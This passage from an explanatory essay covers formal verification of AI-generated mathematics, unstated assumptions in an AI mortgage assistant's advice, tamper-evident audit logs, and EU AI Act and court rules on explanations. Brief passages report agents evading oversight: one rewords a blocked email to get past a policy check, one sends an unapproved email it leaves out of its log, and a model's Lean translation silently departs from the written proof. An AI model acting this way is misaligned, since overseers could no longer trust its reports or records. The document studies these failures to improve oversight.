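The kernel also can't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

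People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement true but weaker than intended, or trivially easy to prove, is more dangerous because the proof will succeed.

For some theorems, reading the statement is a large job. The company Axiom used AI to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks in the mathematics of symmetry. According to Xena, the file that contains the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which hold the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it. The proof is evidence against a slip in the definition of one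 group, because such a slip would probably leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the whole statement easier to prove.

Checking can also require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he knew what to check, but the 13 million lines of code needed more memory than his computer had. He couldn't confirm anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

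On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Around 45% came with some Lean code, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised more as it became available. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that two dependent papers used. Much as when the 4% rate was withdrawn, one step failed and the results that had no other support had to be withdrawn too.

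According to Xena, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is expected, since a sign error that breaks an argument would normally stop a formal version from passing the kernel. But it isn't strong evidence for the value of the code. All three withdrawals came from one error, and over half of the manuscripts had no code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not have been in one without code.

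A paper's Lean code also doesn't always cover its main result. By Xena's count, 290 theorems have Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" beside the title could easily assume that the code covers the main result.

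A written proof can be wrong even when the formal statement is right and the formal proof passes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a GPT-6 model a written proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned code that passed. Anyone who took the code as a check on the written argument would have approved a false factorisation.

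Bastounis and colleagues found a similar gap in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument. None of this casts doubt on the main theorem, which the Lean code proves by its own route, and the researchers take no position on whether the written proof is correct. But a mathematician who borrows the lemma in its m + 4 form relies on a result that the computer didn't check.

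Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. Their argument applies to a method that would have to work for every possible text. A mathematician can still compare one lemma with one piece of code, which is how they found the gap.

The Lean Language Reference advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For those it recommends a tool called comparator:

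1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, without a proof.
2. The AI supplies a file with the same statement and a proof.
3. The tool checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and, in the strictest mode, that several independently written kernels accept it.

Independent kernels help because a single kernel can have a bug that lets a false theorem through, and Lean's has had one. The first step, writing the trusted file, still depends on a person. If that person leaves out a condition, the tool will check a proof of the wrong theorem.

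### Assumptions that nobody stated

All these methods work on assumptions that someone has written down, but the harmful assumptions are often ones nobody thought of. In March, nobody stated the assumption that the customer's other spending was ordinary. If she pays 1,400 a month for childcare, she would have 645.17 left after childcare and the mortgage payment for food, heating and everything else.

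The assistant could list its assumptions with each answer, but it isn't clear what the list should contain. Any argument becomes valid if someone adds the assumption "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion", but adding it doesn't help the investigator. A more useful list would contain the assumptions that the argument needs. People preparing for law-school admission tests learn to find these by denying a statement and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If we deny that the customer's other spending is ordinary, "she can afford this loan" no longer follows, but "the loan passes the bank's test" still does. The childcare assumption is necessary for the conclusion the customer thought she had read, but not for the one the bank meant.

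A language model can score well on a test of finding such assumptions without understanding the arguments. In one test, the model reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses which of two statements connects them. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The correct choice is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. BERT, a language model from 2018, got 77% of these questions right, close to the 80% scored by untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that it was relying on giveaway words such as "not". When they rebuilt the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance. Modern models are much more capable, but tests of them still need to be checked for such clues.

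*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested a related skill with newer models. It gave them problems with exactly one necessary fact missing and asked which question would supply it. The models did very well on school mathematics but got only about 40–50% right on logic and planning problems. They often failed even when they could solve the same problem with the missing fact included, so a model that reasons well from premises may still not notice that one is missing. This fits fairly well with Park and colleagues' finding that models had the most trouble with missing steps. AI has improved quickly since both studies, and today's models might do much better. Neither study covered advice to customers, where no answer key lists what the advice left out.

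Comparing two independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many assumptions are missing from both. Suppose a mortgage adviser names 10 assumptions behind the March answer, a debt counsellor names 8, and 4 are on both lists. If they worked independently, the adviser found half of the counsellor's assumptions, and so probably about half of all the assumptions. That suggests a total of around 20, of which the two lists together contain 14. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many bugs their inspections missed. The estimate is usually too low, because everyone notices the obvious ones. Two lists from the same AI model would probably overlap a great deal, so they could look nearly complete even if many assumptions were missing.

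A model can also list an assumption that sounds sensible but played no part in its answer. The investigator can test for this by changing the assumption and checking whether the answer changes, which takes only a calculator for the bank's formula.

| Assumption | Value in March | The loan stops passing when it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest rate | 4% | Above about 4.8% |
| Net income | 3,000 | Below about 2,728 |
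| Cap | 35% | Below about 31.8% |

Each row changes only one figure, so the table can make the answer look more robust than it is. The loan passes if only the rate changes, to 4.5%, or only the income changes, to 2,850. If both change, it fails because the payment of 1,013.37 exceeds the limit of 997.50.

To test the assistant itself, the investigator would replay the March question many times with a rate of 5% instead of 4%. By the formula, the verdict should change, so if the assistant keeps answering that the loan is affordable, its verdict doesn't depend on the rate the way its explanation implies. Without a formula, an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because it might have a second, independent source of support. In the file with two calculations, for instance, the answer for a customer who earns 3,500 is still "affordable" after R4 is withdrawn, although R4 is an essential part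 of the first set.

The same kind of test can uncover assumptions that nobody listed. The bank could send the assistant pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as the customer's postcode or age. If the verdict changes when it shouldn't, the assistant is using something it hasn't disclosed. The bank could also add 1,400 a month of childcare costs to the question. If the assistant still answered "affordable" without comment, that would reveal the childcare assumption. Somebody has to think of testing childcare first, most likely because of a complaint like this customer's. The bank can then give the assumption an identifier and look for other customers with children who got the same answer.

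## What a record must contain and how it is protected

The bank can find the other customers who got the same answer only if it recorded what they asked and what the assistant told them. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that lets someone reconstruct and review them later. Many companies keep only what their software logs by default, which helps engineers fix faults but may leave out what an investigator needs.

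### Starting from the investigator's questions

The safer way to design a record is to list the questions a later checker will ask and work out which fields are needed to answer each one. Nian and colleagues prove that a single missing field can make it impossible to tell from the log whether a rule was followed, however many entries there are. For example, if a bank's log contains income figures but not their sources, the bank can't show that its assistant took them from a verified source in even one of a million conversations.

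| Question | What the record needs | What companies might keep instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the customer ask? | Her own words, and any rewritten version the model received | Only the rewritten version |
| What did the system see? | Instructions, retrieved passages, stored notes and account data | Only the sources cited in the answer |
| Which system was it? | A hash of the whole configuration | A product name |
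| What did it do? | Each tool call with its inputs and result, including failed attempts | The call without its result |
| What did it assume? | Each stated assumption, with an identifier | Nothing |
| What did it tell her? | The text on her screen, after any filters | The model's unfiltered output |
| Who approved its use? | The person, the reasons, the scope and any conditions | An email |

A record should include failed attempts because they can change the meaning of a successful one. Nian and colleagues describe an AI agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, then rewords the email and gets a person's approval. A record of only the second attempt would not show whether the agent had followed the policy from the start or found a way around it.

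A recorded approval may not show that the required approval was given. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that states "a person approves every external email". For one email to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window. But the firm's policy requires a prior approval that names the recipient and the attachment, and the server that issues these approvals has none for that email. The confirmation shows only that the chat software logged a click under someone's account. Zhao recommends settling the exact policy, the actions and dates it covers, who writes each record, and what would count as a violation before anyone opens the records.

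For the March answer, a short record might look like this:

```
20 Jan           APPROVAL  Lending committee: may answer mortgage
                           questions if each answer says what the
                           test leaves out
12 Mar 10:02:07  SYSTEM    configuration hash 7c1e...
       10:02:07  ASKED     "Can I afford to borrow 200,000
                           over 30 years?"
       10:02:08  SEEN      net income 3,000 (account summary)
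       10:02:08  SEEN      stored note: "test already explained
                           to this customer"
       10:02:08  SEEN      lending policy v12, section 4.2,
                           hash a93f...: cap 35% of net income
       10:02:09  DID       looked up 30-year rate: 4%
       10:02:09  DID       calculated monthly payment: 954.83
       10:02:11  ASSUMED   R4: rate stays at 4% for 30 years
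       10:02:12  TOLD      "This loan is affordable. At 4%..."
```

A real record would contain the full answer. From this record, the investigator can see in a few minutes that the 4% came from the rate table and that the 3,000 came from the customer's account, not from her message. They can also see that the software supplied the false note and that the answer broke the committee's condition. They would still need a payslip to check whether the income was right, and replays to find out whether the note caused the omission. The assumption that her other spending is ordinary doesn't appear in the record because nobody stated it.

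### Recording decisions along with technical events

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail whose main idea is to keep the committee's approval and the conversation in the same record. It begins when an organisation chooses or trains a model and continues through testing, deployment, monitoring and any incidents. Small programs attached to existing software write an entry whenever something relevant happens, such as a change to the live instructions. Every entry has a few core fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model and the deployment.

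The trail has separate entries for three kinds of human decision. An approval allows something to go ahead, a risk waiver permits an exception to a normal control for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation is a formal statement, for example that the organisation has a licence for its data. Each entry records the person responsible, the reasons and the scope. Suppose a manager at the bank waived the weekly review of sample conversations from February to April because of staff shortages. An investigator searching the trail for March would find the waiver next to the technical events. If the manager had only sent an email, the investigator might never learn that the review had stopped.

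The storage is append-only, meaning software can add entries but not change or delete them. Auditors can filter the trail by model or deployment, put the events in order, compare two releases, and export the part they need. The system can also log these exports to show who has looked at the trail. An industry could add rules that a program checks, such as requiring an approval before any entry that puts a system into service.

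Ojewale and colleagues built part of this as a small open-source Python library. A developer adds a few lines of code to record a training run, and a manager records an approval by answering questions in a command-line tool. Both kinds of entry go into one file, which another function checks for alterations. This shows that a single log can combine technical events and human decisions without much change to existing software. The paper doesn't report a trial with auditors or in a working bank, so it's unclear whether investigators would find what they need.

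For each question and answer, the library stores hashes and, optionally, a short preview. This protects privacy, but it would be a poor choice for the mortgage assistant. The bank could use the hash to confirm a copy of the March answer if the customer had kept one, but otherwise it wouldn't know what the assistant had told her.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A log is tamper-evident if people can detect later changes to it. Storing a hash with each entry isn't enough, because anyone who can change the entry can replace its hash as well. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the previous one:

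h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)),

where e(i) is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value.

A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last four digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to 1. Suppose the customer takes home 2,700, but the bank's account data gave the assistant 3,000. In September, the employee responsible for that data changes the income in the log to 2,700, to make it look as if the model had the right figure and misjudged the loan.

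| Entry | Hash in March | Hash recalculated after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income: 3,000, changed to 2,700 | 3007 | 2707 |
| Cap: 35 | 1084 | 8984 |
| Payment, rounded: 955 | 8543 | 3843 |

The second hash in March, for instance, is 7 × 3,007 + 35 = 21,084, which leaves 1084. If the employee changes only the income, anyone who recalculates the hashes will get 2707 for the first entry and find 3007 in the log. If the employee replaces that hash too, the second hash no longer matches. To hide the change, the employee must replace every later hash, and the chain then ends in 3843 instead of 8543.

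The toy function is easy to cheat. Changing the cap from 35 to 2,135 would bring the second hash back to 1084 and leave the third unchanged. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

A computer can recalculate a long chain quickly, so an employee who controls the whole log can rewrite it and leave a chain that passes every check. The bank therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone it doesn't control, such as an outside auditor or a timestamping service. If an auditor has held the hash 8543 since March, a chain with 3843 at the same point must have been rewritten. The bank could still rewrite entries added since it last sent a hash, up to a day's worth if it sends one daily.

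The auditor should also hold a count of the entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, points out that removing the newest entries from a valid chain leaves a shorter chain that is also valid. Ojewale and colleagues say that auditors can detect such a cut by recalculating the chain, but this works only if they have a hash or a count from outside the log. An older definition of tamper evidence, by Crosby and Wallach in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, requires whoever keeps the log to prove to auditors that entries are still there and that the log is consistent with what they saw before.

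### Missing entries

Entries can also disappear by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets permission for a $450 refund and pays it. The database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the chain passes its check, although nothing in it shows who allowed the refund.

Shaw tested a system that avoids this by saving each decision to the chain before it answers the agent. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error. Across 70 runs with deliberate crashes, network failures and full disks, the system handled 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached an agent was in the chain. In a comparison that let the database confirm writes before they were safely on disk, crashes erased seven decisions that agents had already received, but every chain still passed its check.

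Recording first creates the opposite problem, since the chain can contain decisions that never arrived. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests got no answer but still left a record, and 4,548 answers came after the agent had stopped waiting. If the bank used this design, the TOLD line would show that the assistant had produced an answer, but not that the customer had seen it. The bank would also have to decide whether to withhold answers when the log fails or send them marked as unrecorded.

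More fundamentally, a chain can't reveal an event that its writer left out. Zhao proves this by comparing two hypothetical months. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email but doesn't log it. The log is the same in both months, so no test of the log alone can distinguish them. Signing the entries or storing their hashes elsewhere doesn't help.

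### False entries and a second writer

A hash chain protects false entries just as well as true ones. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by altering a coding agent's harness, the software that runs an AI agent and usually writes its log. They made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in 14 others. The harness's own hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

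Logs can be incomplete even when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 unmodified runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. None of the 16 harnesses and similar frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

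Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. The researchers made small changes to 115 logs and had AI models and people judge whether each log had been altered. One model caught 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people caught 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

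Comparing the log with an independent record worked much better. Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, along with the programs the agent started and the files it changed, in a place the harness couldn't reach. A program then looked for anything that appeared in only one of the two records. In a separate set of runs, with its rules fixed beforehand, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about altered or invented content on 84 unaltered logs. It also flagged 15 of those logs for missing content, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them.

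A second record can miss problems too. When a harness showed the model a false test result and logged the same result, the traffic record also contained it. Only the record of the programs that had run revealed that the result was false.

The bank could easily add a second writer by having its web server keep a copy of every answer it displays. If the assistant's log contained a childcare warning and the server's copy didn't, the investigator would know something had removed it in between. But if the account summary wrongly gave her income as 3,000, both records could contain the same error.

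### Records made at the time and accounts written later

Without a proper log, the bank might ask the assistant in September why it called the loan affordable. The assistant would probably reply that 954.83 is below 1,050. But if the false note is no longer in its memory, the assistant could mention it only by chance, and a new explanation isn't evidence of what the software supplied in March.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) argues that records of important decisions should be produced as part of the work, not pieced together later from prompts and outputs. Seck's system, Cognitive Core, divides a decision into steps such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging a draft conclusion, and writes each result to a hash chain. When the system chooses its own next step, it records the choice and the reason before carrying it out. It also decides whether a person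 must review the case before the decision takes effect.

Seck compared it with two common prompting methods, ReAct and Plan-and-Solve, on 11 appeals by patients whose health insurers had refused to pay for treatment. A silent error is a wrong decision that would have taken effect without review.

| System | Correct decisions | Silent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive Core | 10 of 11 | 0 |
| ReAct | 6 of 11 | 5 |
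| Plan-and-Solve | 5 of 11 | 6 |

The paper gives Cognitive Core a score of 10 out of 11, but its text says the system made two wrong decisions, and its table marks both as wrong. Counting the table's rows gives 9 correct decisions, or 82%, which is still well ahead of the other systems.

Cognitive Core's zero for silent errors is less impressive than it looks because the system sent seven of the 11 cases to a person, according to the same table. Choosing seven at random would have caught both errors about 38% of the time. The other two systems had no comparable review step, so every error they made counted as silent.

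The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the records. Cognitive Core differed from the other systems in its steps, checks and review rules, and Seck designed the cases to expose the failures Cognitive Core was meant to prevent. The test involved no investigators, so it didn't measure whether records made at the time of a decision help them more than later reconstructions do. To measure that, researchers would have to give one group of investigators the original records and another group reconstructions of the same decisions, then compare what each group found.

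The better reason to keep records early is that later methods can only use what survives. When the logs are gone, a technique reported by Nian and colleagues can help identify which of several AI agents wrote each part of a text. It attributed about 82–87% of the text correctly, but only 22–24% in a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers. It can't establish whether the agents followed a policy. It also works only if the agents leave a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words, so it must be set up before they write.

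A record made at the time can still be wrong, however well the bank protects it. Wang and colleagues treat a link's assurance, meaning how well the record is protected, separately from its origin. In the sample record, the software observed the calculator's result, but the model only declared that it was assuming a constant rate. Storing both entries in the same hash chain would make them equally hard to alter, but it would not make the model's statement about its own reasoning more reliable.

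Wang and colleagues use three levels of assurance: logged, tamper-evident and attested. The published descriptions of the systems they compared don't mention tamper-evident or attested records. Some systems may have protections that their descriptions leave out, but the descriptions and the results for the 16 frameworks suggest that ordinary logs are still the norm. These logs are adequate for a developer fixing her own program, but a customer in a dispute with the bank has more reason to worry because the bank could edit the log.

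### What detailed records cost

The sample record contains a customer's income and a private question about her finances. Thousands of such records would be valuable to a thief, and staff could misuse them. Ojewale and colleagues also warn against letting audit logs be used to monitor workers and users. Records can expose trade secrets as well, such as the bank's instructions to the assistant or a supplier's filters.

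Storage is a smaller problem for a chat program. If each mortgage record took 50 kilobytes, a million would take 50 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Agents that work for hours produce much more data, and keeping a second record adds to the total. The independent record that Dai and colleagues kept needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked. In practice it took 2.78 times as much because they saved repeated copies of some files.

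Recording also takes time. In Shaw's system, saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision. One laptop could typically handle about 58 decisions a second for a single organisation, or five million a day. That is probably enough for a mortgage assistant but not for a large payment network.

Each of the usual remedies makes some later checks harder.

| Remedy | What it does | What the bank gives up |
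| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective capture | Stores fewer details | Answers to questions nobody anticipated |
| Redaction with hashes | Deletes old content without breaking the chain | The deleted content |
| Tiered access | Limits who can read sensitive entries | Checks by people without access |
| Search tools | Pick out relevant entries | Whatever the tools miss |

Selective capture is the simplest option. Zhao suggests that a second record should hold only the fields needed to decide whether the system followed its policy. For the bank's affordability rule, those are the payment, the income and the cap. But a record of only those figures would not show that the childcare warning was missing, and the bank had no reason to think of childcare until a customer complained. It would be better to keep full conversations while complaints are likely, and only selected fields after that.

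The bank stores the text separately and puts only its hash in the entry. The chain depends on that hash rather than the text, so every link still matches after the bank deletes the text. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that clears old content this way, keeps the entry's other fields, and adds a new entry to record the deletion.

A hash doesn't hide a value that people can guess, however. If the customer's income is a whole number below 10,000, anyone with its hash can find the income in a moment by trying every possibility. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to the income before hashing it. *Mandato* (2026) uses hash commitments, which serve a similar purpose and also let an organisation reveal a value later and prove that it matches the record. Once the bank deletes both the income and the random number, nobody can recover the income from the hash, but the bank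 also can't use the hash to confirm a figure the customer kept.

Tiered access keeps the content but restricts who can read it. The bank's complaints team might see whole conversations, while an outside auditor sees only times, hashes and approvals until a dispute requires more. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the content of entries and lets the operator disclose them one at a time. To protect a supplier's secrets, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier publish a signed reference to its own log entry, with a few harmless details. The bank could then show which supplier record its answer depended on, but it would still need the supplier's cooperation to read that record.

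Restricting access weakens outside checks because the hidden material may be what an auditor needs. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting the structure of a record, meaning its entries, links and order, separately from its content. An auditor could then detect a deleted or reordered entry without seeing private details such as a person's income, but couldn't tell whether those details were correct.

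In a large log, an investigator may not find a relevant entry even though it was recorded. Filters help when the investigator knows the customer and the date. For longer tasks, *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) groups log entries and links each claim in the result to the actions and checks behind it. A reviewer can start from the claim instead of reading the log from the beginning, but may overlook an entry if the software failed to link it.

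An AI model could also search the log and draft findings. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recommends that ordinary software produce the evidence, that the model work only from records it can't change, and that a person sign off on the result after reading the cited entries as well as the model's summary. That check is needed because, in tests by Dai and colleagues, all three AI readers overestimated the share of their evidence that came from anything other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Reading the cited entries would catch a mistake in the summary but not an important entry the model left out, so the bank should also have someone read a random sample of complete conversations.

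## Who is owed an explanation and who may inspect the record

In September the customer may be entitled to an explanation, but she has no general right to read the bank's log. Regulators and courts can often demand the log without first finding out whether she understood the answer. Under European Union law, the two entitlements belong to different people and start on different dates.

### Logs and explanations in the EU AI Act

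Most duties in the EU AI Act concern high-risk systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If the mortgage assistant counted as high-risk, the bank would probably be both, and the company that rents out the underlying model would be a supplier.

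| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Whom it mainly serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | A system that can log events automatically | Whoever monitors the system |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions for interpreting the system's output and its logs | Deployer |
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, kept for 10 years | Authorities |
| 19 | Provider | Logs under its control, kept for at least six months | Authorities |
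| 26 | Deployer | Its own logs, kept for at least six months, and notice to the people affected | Authorities and affected people |
| 86 | Deployer | An explanation of a decision | The affected person |

The logging duty is quite general. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, which gives the official wording, logs must help people spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Only systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must record a minimum set of fields, such as when each use began and ended and who verified a match. The provider of a credit system must decide for itself what to record. Its log could arguably satisfy Article 12 without including something like the false note in the assistant's memory.

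RGPD's *Article 19*, an unofficial copy of the Act's text, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The software vendor Flux Point Studios gives the same minimum for deployers in its guide to the Act. The assistant answered on 12 March, so a bank that kept its logs for exactly six months could delete this one on 12 September, perhaps days before the complaint arrived. It would still have the technical documentation, but that describes the system in general and wouldn't include the customer's income. The bank would struggle to defend such a short period for advice about a 30-year loan. Financial institutions must also keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

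The European Commission's *Article 86* lets the affected person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It doesn't mention logs or technical documentation, and it applies only when the deployer takes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her. In March, the assistant gave advice and the customer, not the bank, made the decision, so Article 86 would probably not help her.

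Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 13, 18, 19 and 26 from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

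The regulation didn't postpone Article 86, which is in another chapter. On its face, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. If they can, deployers already owe explanations but don't yet have to keep the logs that would support them.

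Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. A private company's system that is already in service when the duties start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The bank could run the same assistant for years without meeting the logging duties. An official checking whether the design had stayed the same would need version records much like the ones those duties are meant to produce.

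People disagree about how much Article 86 adds. According to an article from the research programme AlgoSoc, its practical impact is likely to be limited, partly because the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. But the GDPR's right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes on the basis of an AI's output. If a loan officer reads the assistant's verdict and then signs the refusal, Article 86 may be more useful. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't state this, but the EU's highest court has interpreted the GDPR similarly.

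### The refused phone contract

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

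An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't told a woman enough. When she tried to enforce the ruling, Vienna's city council decided that the company had met its obligation, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went back to court, and the judges in Vienna asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how those data led to the result, because otherwise she couldn't express her view or contest the decision. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it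 might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

Suppose the mortgage customer applies in July and the bank's software automatically refuses the loan because the payment of 954.83 exceeds the new limit of 900. The bank could tell her that it used her net income of 3,000, that payments may take up at most 30% of net income, and that the loan would have passed with an income of 3,183. If she takes home 3,200, she will see that she has grounds to object. Sending her the formula for monthly payments instead wouldn't satisfy the Court.

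The words "actually applied" may cause trouble for companies that use language models, because a reason the model writes afterwards may not describe the procedure that produced the decision. The judgment concerned a credit-scoring system, so it's hard to predict how a court would treat a language model. A bank could avoid much of the difficulty by having ordinary software compare the payment with the cap and using the model only to write the letter. It would also need a record of the figures the software used, so the right to an explanation depends on record-keeping here, even though the judgment didn't deal with logs.

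The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was true. Its appointed expert thought she should receive the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check the explanation, he added a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice didn't make this material part of the explanation. It pointed out that CK could use her separate right of access to personal data to check the data about her and obtain the credit profile that led to the refusal. She could then see the inputs and the result, but would have to rely largely on the company's account of how it got from one to the other.

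A supervisory authority or a court can inspect more than the person requesting an explanation can. If a company believes that the information it owes someone contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had ruled out access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company can still keep its formula from a customer, but it can't decide alone that the formula is a trade secret.

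The right of access would help the mortgage customer even in March, when the bank made no decision about her. The income of 3,000 is data about her, and so is the false note that the assistant had already explained the test to her. It shouldn't matter that the bank's own software wrote the note, because the Court treated a credit profile that a company had generated as personal data too. If she asked for her data, she might find the note before the investigator did.

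The Court's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling of 2019. If a bank kept its logs for only six months, they would be gone long before a dispute like this one ended.

### Who may open the log

Authorities can inspect an AI system before a customer has received an explanation. Article 26, as quoted by the compliance software company Blue Note Logic, will require deployers of high-risk systems to cooperate with any action an authority takes in relation to those systems. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination agencies, can also obtain documentation. Since the 2026 amendments, they request it from the authority that supervises the AI system, and that authority gets it from the company if necessary.

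The 2026 regulation makes the European Commission's AI Office the inspector for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises, copy data, question staff and record their answers. They can also order a company to explain its AI system or to keep documents the office may need, and they can appoint outside experts to help. The affected person, by contrast, gets an explanation and her own data.

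The AI Office can impose fines up to five years after an infringement, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months. An order to keep documents does not bring back any that were deleted before it arrived.

National authorities would still oversee the bank's assistant, since the bank didn't develop the model. The customer can't open the assistant's log, but she can complain to an authority that can inspect it.

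Canada's rules for banks are written almost entirely for inspectors. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the country's financial regulator, covers AI in its guideline on model risk, E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, document them, and have people who didn't develop a model review it. The guideline is meant to protect institutions from bad models and gives customers no right to an explanation. A Canadian bank could therefore satisfy the regulator about a mortgage assistant without explaining the assistant's answers to customers, unless another law required it to.

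### Having to explain without the evidence

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis published in November 2026, Piernot and Ana Jankov argue that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A decision may come from a chain of models, data sources, software and people in several organisations. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents, settings or later processing that shaped a particular result.

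In the mortgage case, the bank would hold its lending policy and the customer's account data. The model company would know which model snapshot produced the answer and whether a filter changed the text, and it might have the only readable copy of the reasoning. If the bank bought its search software from a third company, that company might hold the list of retrieved passages. The customer would still complain to the bank, and naming its suppliers wouldn't be an adequate answer.

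Some deployers seem unaware of the problem. An article published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals describes gaps that its author repeatedly found when helping companies prepare for the Act, including the belief that evidence about a high-risk system is "the vendor's job".

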